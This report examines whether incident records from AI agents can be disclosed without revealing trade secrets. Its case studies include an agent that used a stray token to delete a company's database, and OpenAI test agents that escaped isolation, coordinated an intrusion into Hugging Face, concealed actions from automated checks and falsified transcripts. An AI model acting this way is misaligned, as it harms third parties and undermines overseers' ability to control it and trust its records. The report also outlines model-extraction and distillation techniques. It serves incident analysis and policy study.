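# Can incident records from AI agents be disclosed without exposing a model's trade secrets?

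## What does an AI agent's record contain, and what counts as a trade secret?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers and online services as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write software, make purchases and manage servers, and sometimes an agent does damage. Someone then has to decide which party's act or omission caused the harm and whether that party fell short of a duty. This is called fault attribution, and it depends on the incident record, which is all the material that anyone preserved about the event, from the agent's instructions to the logs of the services it used. Several companies usually hold pieces of that record, and some object that handing over their piece would reveal how their models work.

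A 2026 case shows how the parts of an agent's record can end up in different places. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, and hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume in nine seconds. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI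 wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since recovered the data.

Crane contacted lawyers. Suppose that PocketOS now asks Cursor and Anthropic for the full record of the run, and Anthropic answers that some of it is proprietary. Nobody has reported such a request or such an answer, so this half of the case is hypothetical. It is a realistic next move, though, because the parties already disagree about fault. Crane writes that Railway's tokens all carried unlimited power. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's token-creation process failed to make the choice obvious. (Railway's own records could settle that one without a word from the AI companies.)

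### One step of an agent

The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. At each step, the scaffold assembles a block of text that starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request. In this case, those instructions were Cursor's rules and project rules that PocketOS had written. The user's request and the results of earlier steps follow. Cursor, whose scaffold builds this text, can keep a copy, and so can Anthropic or whichever cloud company runs the model. PocketOS has its own request and rules, but may not have Cursor's.

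The model may then write a chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Next it issues a tool call, a request for the scaffold to run something. The destructive tool call was a web request containing the name of an operation, "volumeDelete", the identifier of a storage volume, and the token. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, and the scaffold passed the system's reply into the next step. The transcript is the ordered record of all these steps.

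Cursor is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use. Anthropic is the developer, which trained the model, and Railway is the tool provider. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the deployer can generally see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, while the tool provider usually sees only what concerns its own service. Railway could still see enough to print the exact command in its public account, and Crane printed the same command.

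Deployers may be able to see an agent's inputs but choose not to store them, to protect users' privacy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A victim who asks for records after three months may therefore get nothing because the records were deleted or never stored, rather than because they are secret.

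The customer can have the chain of thought without being able to read it. According to Anthropic's documentation, thinking on Opus 4.6 is off until the customer's software turns it on, so PocketOS would first have to ask Cursor whether it had done so. On Claude 5 and later models, thinking is on by default, but the customer sees no text without requesting a summary. The full chain of thought reaches the customer encrypted, in a field that AWS's *Thinking encryption* calls the signature. The blogger 0o_MrPatrick_o0 opened the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool saves on the user's disk and found 600 characters of signature and no reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, according to the blogger's post, *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning of its hosted models. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can get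 a summary, a count of the reasoning tokens (the fragments of text the model produced) and encrypted items that they can pass back but not open.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken. It generated that answer after the deletion, so although the answer may be accurate, it is no substitute for whatever the model wrote before it sent the command.

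### The layers of the record

It helps to sort this material by how far it lies from the model's own machinery.

| Layer | What it contains | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | Tool calls, replies, errors, times | Deployer; tool provider for its own service; often the victim |
| Inputs | System prompt, user's request, files and web pages the agent read | Deployer; developer while it keeps logs; user for the user's own part |
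| Configuration and versions | Model version, settings, permissions, scaffold code, change logs | Deployer and developer, each for its own part |
| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | Developer in readable form; customers often have only a summary or an encrypted copy |
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes text | Whoever runs the model, and seldom stored |
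| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model and determine its behaviour | Developer, unless it has published them |
| Training data and methods | What the model learned from, and how | Developer |

"Model internals" strictly means the activations and the weights, though a broader definition adds training data and methods. The record's upper layers show what the agent received, what it did and how the companies had set it up, so they fall outside both definitions. The chain of thought is harder to classify because it is text that the model outputs, but developers guard it much as they guard the internals.

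An investigator would first ask mostly for records from the upper layers. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. They write that to diagnose it properly, investigators would need detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences. They don't list weights or training data. They add that a severe incident could justify deeper access to the model itself, for instance to re-run the event, so the lower layers are sometimes relevant.

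### The legal test

The US federal definition of a trade secret is in section 1839(3) of title 18, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), nearly any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the test was based on what "the public" knew. Congress changed this to people who can obtain economic value from the information, so a technique that every AI laboratory knows is not a trade secret, even if few people outside the field know it. Reverse engineering and independent derivation do not count as improper means.

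The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, exclude "trivial information" and treat likely harm to the holder's ability to compete as a sign of commercial value. Testing a lawfully possessed product is a lawful way to learn its secrets, unless a contract forbids it.

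Weights easily meet these conditions if the developer keeps them on its own guarded servers. They are expensive to produce, and a rival who had them would have the model. Training data and methods meet the conditions about as easily, except for anything the developer has already published. Activations depend on the weights and normally stay on the same servers, so the developer also has a strong claim that they are trade secrets.

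The trade secret claim is very weak for the items at the top of the table. Railway designed the deletion command and received it, and two parties have published it online. Any Cursor customer can also watch the agent issue similar commands, so it is hard to see what Anthropic could claim in it. PocketOS might have its own claim, because results can contain client data and the directive's recitals mention information on customers among the things that businesses protect as trade secrets.

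Among the inputs, the request belongs to the user, while a system prompt can be the deployer's trade secret if the deployer keeps it confidential and the wording gives it some advantage over competitors. But Crane recognised the rules the agent cited as consistent with language Cursor had documented, and text that is already in public documentation cannot be a trade secret. In the configuration, the model's name and version are hardly secret when the customer chose the model from a menu, and Ezell and colleagues want the exact version in every incident report. The scaffold's source code and the design of its filters may contain engineering that competitors lack, which could make them trade secrets.

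The last item is the chain of thought, and whether it counts as a trade secret seems to depend on quantity. Encrypting it is good evidence of reasonable measures to keep it secret. Its commercial value lies mainly in what rivals could learn from it, above all by training their own models on it. A few paragraphs about a mismatched credential are nearly trivial, unlike a hundred thousand such chains. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, provides that a compilation or combination of information may still qualify, and the directive likewise protects information "as a body". A developer could therefore have a sound claim over its logs in bulk but a poor one over the single transcript that a victim wants.

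A model's raw reasoning is not inherently secret. OpenAI's hosted models do not return it, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight gpt-oss models do.

### Objections that are not about trade secrets

For the hosted models, OpenAI has also given a reason unrelated to competitors. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes the use of summaries to safety. That would not defeat a trade secret claim, because neither legal test depends on the holder's motive. But it does mean that a refusal to disclose may rest on several grounds, each of which calls for a different remedy.

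Privacy law protects the people who appear in the data. An agent that reads a rental firm's database copies drivers' names into its transcript. Chan and colleagues note that agent logs may count as personal data under European law. The trade secrets directive does not change data protection law, including a person's right to see data about themselves. Investigators can often meet a privacy objection by removing names, or by asking for totals where they do not need individual entries, and neither step affects the developer's trade secrets.

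Some objections to disclosure are about security, meaning what an attacker could do with the record. The command that deleted the database contained a working token. Crane and Abdelwahab both printed the command with the token masked and the volume's identifier shortened, and a reader still has everything needed to understand the deletion. Other security objections are harder to resolve, such as when a log would show how to get past a filter that is still in use. That objection weakens once the company has fixed the filter.

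Legal privilege depends on why someone created a document. American courts protect "work product", material that a party prepares for litigation. Potomac Law's *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling, *Morgan v. V2X*, that extended this protection to a self-represented litigant's conversations with AI. A log that software wrote automatically, before anyone was thinking of a lawsuit, does not seem to qualify. According to K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026), recent decisions make clear that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are discoverable, so the other side can demand them. An analysis of the log that a company's lawyers commission afterwards may well be privileged, even though the log is not.

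### Three kinds of disclosure

An objection to disclosure also depends on who would see the material. Publication is the most drastic form of disclosure. Crane and Railway both chose to publish their own parts of the record. According to the directive's recitals, once a trade secret is public, its holder cannot return to the position they had before.

Disclosure to an investigator or a court puts the material before a limited group of people who have a duty to keep it confidential. Ezell and colleagues base their proposals on this option. Incident reports would include redacted logs, developers and deployers would keep complete logs for investigators who ask, and investigators could examine the most sensitive systems on the company's premises. Trade secret law does not prevent this. The European Union's directive leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to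 authorities or courts in the public interest. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, it lets judges restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers, who must keep the contents confidential even after the case ends. Those rules would not govern a claim by PocketOS for its lost data, but they show that information can remain a trade secret after an opponent has read it.

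The narrowest kind of disclosure reveals only a verified fact. An independent examiner might read Cursor's whole system prompt and certify that, at the moment of the deletion, it contained a rule against destructive commands. PocketOS would learn that fact without seeing the prompt's wording. Cryptographic methods can verify some facts with less reliance on an examiner. The weakness is that someone has to know in advance what to ask. If the prompt also contained an exception allowing the agent to delete staging volumes, a truthful certificate about the rule would omit it.

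## What could a rival learn from an agent's records?

A developer that refuses to disclose records could be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that any useful record of an agent's run would expose the model's weights or the methods used to produce them. If that were true, investigators would always have to choose between evidence and trade secrets. The weaker claim is that some parts of the record, especially the chain of thought, would help competitors who obtained them.

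### What companies and trade bodies have said

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists reasons that include user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep its reasoning presentable, and did not want users to see the unpresentable parts. OpenAI did not explain the competitive advantage. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

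The same announcement included o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems, so OpenAI evidently did not think a handful of examples would expose the model's trade secrets. Its conduct in 2026 also suggests that it considered limited disclosure acceptable. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let outside investigators read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts but restricted what they could publish, partly citing intellectual property, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

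Trading firms had a similar argument with a US regulator. In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep their source code and hand it over on request, without a subpoena. The first consultation drew 54 comment letters, and opposition to the source code provision was one of the main themes, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020). A revised version in 2016 required a majority vote of the commissioners before staff could demand code. The Futures Industry Association still had "grave concerns". Its president, Walt Lukken, argued that source code deserves the same legal protection as any other intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *FIA rejects CFTC proposal on access to source code*.

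One of the commissioners, J. Christopher Giancarlo, voted against the revision. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he conceded that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena, but objected that the new procedure would take away the owner's chance to contest the scope, timing and manner of the demand. He also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. A former employee of another financial regulator had recently admitted to losing two thumb drives with thousands of its files. Giancarlo wrote that if the CFTC was serious about confidentiality, it could promise to read code only on the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterwards.

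Giancarlo also pointed out that a trading firm would be liable for producing its software supplier's code, which it did not control. Cursor would have the same problem if someone demanded Anthropic's records from it. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 and rejected compelling firms to hand over source code without a subpoena.

The industry won a dispute over who could demand the source code and who would look after the copy, which is a narrower point than the strong claim. Source code also reveals more than most of an agent's record does. A trading firm's code contains its strategy, and the closest equivalents in an agent are the scaffold's code and the weights. A list of the agent's actions is more like a list of the firm's trades.

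### Weights

A transcript does not contain the model's weights, and a single transcript is far too small to encode them. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so one trillion weights serves here as a round figure. Large production models typically store each weight in 4 or 8 bits (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. A very long transcript of five million tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, fills 20 megabytes, or 1/25,000 of that.

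When there are many transcripts, their size is a weaker reason to think a rival couldn't recover the model's weights from them. At 20 megabytes each, 1,300 transcripts would fill 26 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes that a small model with 32 billion weights needs. The better argument is that transcripts hold the wrong kind of information. Much of the text is files and command output that the agent read. The rest is the words the model produced, without the numbers it computed to choose them.

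Researchers have used those numbers to learn about a model's architecture. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can have 100,000 entries. It gets the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix that forms the model's last layer:

z = W h

Here z is the list of scores, W is the last layer and h is the hidden state. If h has 2,048 entries, the lists of scores can vary in at most 2,048 independent directions, however many an attacker collects. Carlini and colleagues therefore sent a model many different prompts, stacked the resulting scores in a large table and counted the independent directions to find the length of h, known as the model's hidden dimension or width. They also recovered W from the same table, up to an unknown linear transformation.

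Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer.

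These attacks worked because the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software uses the models, showed the probabilities of several candidate tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by 2026 most providers showed at most the probability of the token the model produced. They found that an attacker who also timed the responses could still make rough estimates of a model's width, depth (the number of layers) and total size. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with more than three billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%.

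The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens of live queries, about 30 times as much text as 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each. Ordinary transcripts also don't include token probabilities. Ellis and colleagues describe another method that needs only text, and estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts the model has memorised. But the attacker has to choose the questions, and any paying customer can ask them. If an incident record left out token probabilities and precise response times, a rival would therefore learn almost nothing from it about the weights that they couldn't learn more easily with an account.

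### Methods

Transcripts reveal somewhat more about a developer's methods. The chain of thought shows habits the model learned in training, such as checking its work or abandoning a failing plan. It does not show what data the developer used or how the developer rewarded the model.

Attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1 suggest that a few chains of thought are not enough to reveal how a model was trained. OpenAI had published some of o1's chains of thought and said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. Other researchers then tried a range of approaches to reproduce the model, including tree search and systems of several agents, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *s1*. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's performance using reinforcement learning with millions of samples and several stages of training. If the published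 chains of thought had revealed the recipe, other groups would probably not have tried so many approaches.

Token budgets, which limit how much text a model may produce on a task, are a more plausible secret. They indicate how much computing power the developer uses and what it gets in return. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their own model's score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57% just by making it think longer. A rival could use a leading developer's figures to plan its own spending. But a developer can black out these figures or replace them with ranges without changing the rest of the transcript.

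Tool names are less useful to a rival, because companies that train on other people's transcripts convert the tool calls to their own format. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model, describes doing this. If the incident happened inside the developer's own systems, the names of internal tools might help an attacker, but that is an objection about security, not trade secrets.

A single record is worth little to a competitor unless it contains a system prompt. A competitor who reads a good prompt once can quickly copy it. The loss would usually fall on the deployer that wrote the prompt, such as Cursor, and the prompt would not reveal how the developer trained the model.

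### Distillation

The best objection to disclosure is that a rival could use the records as training data. In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes copying a model's abilities in this way from recovering its weights or architecture. The student has its own weights and may have a different design. A developer can therefore lose part of its lead through distillation even if its weights and training methods stay secret.

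To distil an agent into a second model, a company collects transcripts of the agent's runs, according to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). A complete incident transcript is the same kind of record. During training, the second model predicts the agent's next token from the run so far, and the training software adjusts that model's weights to make the agent's actual choice more likely.

Surprisingly little data can be enough to improve a rival's model. Muennighoff and colleagues put about 59,000 questions to a Google model whose API returned its reasoning, and selected 1,000 of the results for difficulty, variety and quality. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights on this selection, which took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. On a competition with 30 problems, the open model went from 8 correct answers to 15, compared with 18 for the Google model. It improved even though only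 53.6% of the training examples had correct answers.

But when the same researchers picked 1,000 examples at random, or for length or variety alone, the results were around 30% worse on average. Using all 59,000 added little. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, so larger collections can still be useful. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the 1,000-example result as evidence that the student's original training had already given it the ability to reason. If so, the examples mainly brought out that ability, and a rival with a strong model of its own would need fewer.

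Newer work on agents shows a similar pattern. *LIMI* (2025) reports an average score of 57.2% on agent tasks after training on 78 carefully chosen samples, compared with 40.9% for a model trained on 10,000. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a small model trained on 2,322 filtered runs beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, at using websites. Other developers use far more runs. One of the training sets for *ZGCM-1* had 22,309, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes more than a million tasks, with an agent run on each. *IQuest-Q1* also says that suitable runs are scarce and come from a narrow range of tasks, which suggests that developers want more.

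The reasoning text seems to be the most valuable part of an agent's records. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small student model scored 74.9% on school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. The difference is probably smaller for agents, because a student model can learn more from a series of tool calls and results than from a bare number. Still, the result supports the developers' decision to guard the chain of thought more closely than the actions.

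Rivals also go to a lot of trouble to get this material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Agentic coding and tool use were among the main targets, and DeepSeek and Moonshot also tried to get Claude's reasoning. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company uses such campaigns to argue for export controls. The figures show how much output a determined competitor can collect without any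 incident records, though not how much the rivals' models improved.

Developers usually show customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, to avoid giving competitors training data. This may protect less than developers hope. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, for small student models, these summaries provide much of the training value of the full reasoning.

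Another option is to reword the reasoning. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, remove the model's self-talk and change the order of its intermediate conclusions. They report that this keeps the information for human readers while disrupting distillation. However, it would be a poor way to prepare evidence, because investigators may need the original order to determine, for example, whether an agent noticed a rule before or after it decided to delete a database.

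In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had encrypted, according to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*. This weakness does not by itself end a trade secret claim, because the law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret.

### One failed run, or 1,300

The distillation objection is very weak for a single incident like the one at PocketOS. One run would be a thousandth of the small dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues used, and less than a twenty-thousandth of the ZGCM-1 set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that failed attempts can teach a student model to diagnose and recover from mistakes, particularly if the transcript includes the correction, but this is a single run that nobody selected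 for its teaching value. If Anthropic's figures are right, the Alibaba campaign averaged more than seven exchanges a second for six weeks, or over 60 in the nine seconds the agent took to delete PocketOS's database. A rival collecting data on that scale has no use for one more transcript of a coding agent at work, even with the raw reasoning included.

METR describes most of the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face incident as very long, "often many millions of tokens". At five million each, they would come to 6.5 billion tokens. If each transcript contained a thousand steps, which is only a guess, the set would hold 1.3 million exchanges, more than eight times the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The transcripts also include raw chains of thought, which customers can't normally get, and most come from an internal model that no customer could use. A rival could cut the long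 runs into shorter examples and keep the best ones.

The set has limits as training data because the agents all worked on the same kind of hacking task, and many spent their time trying to cheat the scoring. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues got their results from examples covering 50 subject areas. Even so, the full set would be useful for training, so OpenAI has a sound reason not to publish all of it.

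The same reasoning applies to many small disclosures. Suppose a law required developers to publish one full transcript, with raw reasoning, for every serious incident. A developer would lose almost nothing from any one publication, but after a thousand incidents a rival would have a collection as large as the one behind s1 and more varied than the Hugging Face transcripts. Developers can fairly object to such a rule. The objection is much weaker when an investigator reads the transcripts in confidence, because a rival could train on them only if they leaked. The developer's main worry should then be how safely the investigator keeps the copy, which is the concern Giancarlo raised about source code.

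## What did investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident see, and what was withheld?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They had no access to the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI could cut non-public information from their report. Their work tests how much investigators can learn about agents' conduct while the developer keeps its secrets.

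The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a short piece of data called a flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the safety filters it uses on its public models, to measure the most the models could do. Two models took part in the attack: an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

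OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But the agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July they began using it to leave each other messages. They also used it to reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

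Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out another way to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Most of them searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

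Investigators could link the attack to OpenAI from ordinary technical records, without needing to read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

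The reasons for the attack were less clear. AI executives called on OpenAI to release more details, and the questions printed by Fortune (2026) included how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 29 July, in an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their terms, scope and findings.

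### Six days at OpenAI

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, joined them. They spent six days there over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, to analyse the data.

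The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and the set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR doesn't list weights or training data among its sources. The team couldn't query the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access too. Without access to the model, the team couldn't do a replay, that is, run the same model again on recorded or altered inputs to see what it would have done. The team could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

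Even without the model, the researchers had far more material than they could read. At five million tokens, the round figure used earlier for this set, one transcript would take a person about 250 hours to read at normal speed, and all 1,300 would take more than 150 working years. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

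METR reports that the analysis agents sometimes made serious errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, sometimes misled the investigators on purpose.

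### The seven questions

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions before the work began. METR calls its answers preliminary.

| Question | Main finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they only for testing? | About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts, plus OpenAI's word on what the research model was for |
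| What instructions did the agents have? | An ExploitGym task, with a rule to use only the specified flaw | Transcripts |
| What did they do, and in what order? | A detailed timeline from the first messages to 13 July | Transcripts and messages, plus technical timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted information about the scorer, and they often recognised that the attack was out of scope | Chains of thought |
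| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Chains of thought and actions |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects involving hundreds of agents | Messages, matched to the transcripts of their writers and readers |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, largely because many tasks were impossible | Transcripts, plus an estimate by ExploitGym's authors that 30–40% of targets could not be exploited as intended |

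The agents' inputs and actions largely answer the questions about instructions, sequence and collaboration. The chain of thought mattered most for motive. On 21 July, OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR later had an analysis agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Distinguishing them using only the agents' actions would be even harder, since either motive could lead an agent to search Hugging Face for private datasets.

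The chains of thought are also evidence of what the agents recognised at the time. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others decided not to take part. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

Some information was missing for reasons other than secrecy. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but a few were off by hours. METR also did not find out why a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process shut them down, and OpenAI's system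 logs might show which one.

### From 30% of the activity to over 90%

On the first visit, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more, and OpenAI brought the total to about 285. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

The researchers used the message board to check how complete this set was. They drew 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, even though OpenAI had looked specifically for the break-in.

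For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers drew another 100 messages, this time on any subject, and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they identified the likely writer, but the transcripts had gaps or ended too early. METR concludes that the final set held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about five percentage points, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

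The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a message from its writer to its readers and reconstruct whole projects. They had also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent and one of the main organisers.

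They also learned on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither company explains whether they do. METR considers large-scale undetected falsification unlikely but can't rule it out, which is a good reason to use logs that reveal any later change.

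The missing 70% of the activity harmed the early drafts more than any trade secret redaction harmed the final report. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding it. When METR proposed a broader set of data in early August, OpenAI replied that collecting it would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to continue with the smaller set as long as it could describe the limits. But an investigator who had only the 285 transcripts, without the message board to compare them with, might never have noticed that most of the activity was missing. In the PocketOS case, Railway's log of the commands it received could be used to check Cursor's transcript in the same way.

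### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI let the researchers see much more than they could publish. Their private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty of these quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. The public version also included dozens of the agents' messages to each other almost word for word, which suggests that OpenAI was more protective of the agents' reasoning than of their actions.

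OpenAI also removed some quantities, including details of transcript lengths and the agents' token budgets. One agent seems to have put the size of its budget in its name, so METR had to print part of the name as "[big]". OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing the budget figures, because they are a plausible trade secret and readers can follow the story knowing only that a budget was large.

OpenAI also redacted how often the agents' virtual computers restarted, how the agents studied the restarts, and part of METR's method for measuring them. METR says the details of the agents' restart project were not material to understanding the incident. However, readers can't fully check METR's estimate of how much activity the restarts erased, because OpenAI also removed some of the reasons behind it.

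The last item was some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model. METR marks where this context is missing but says nothing about its content.

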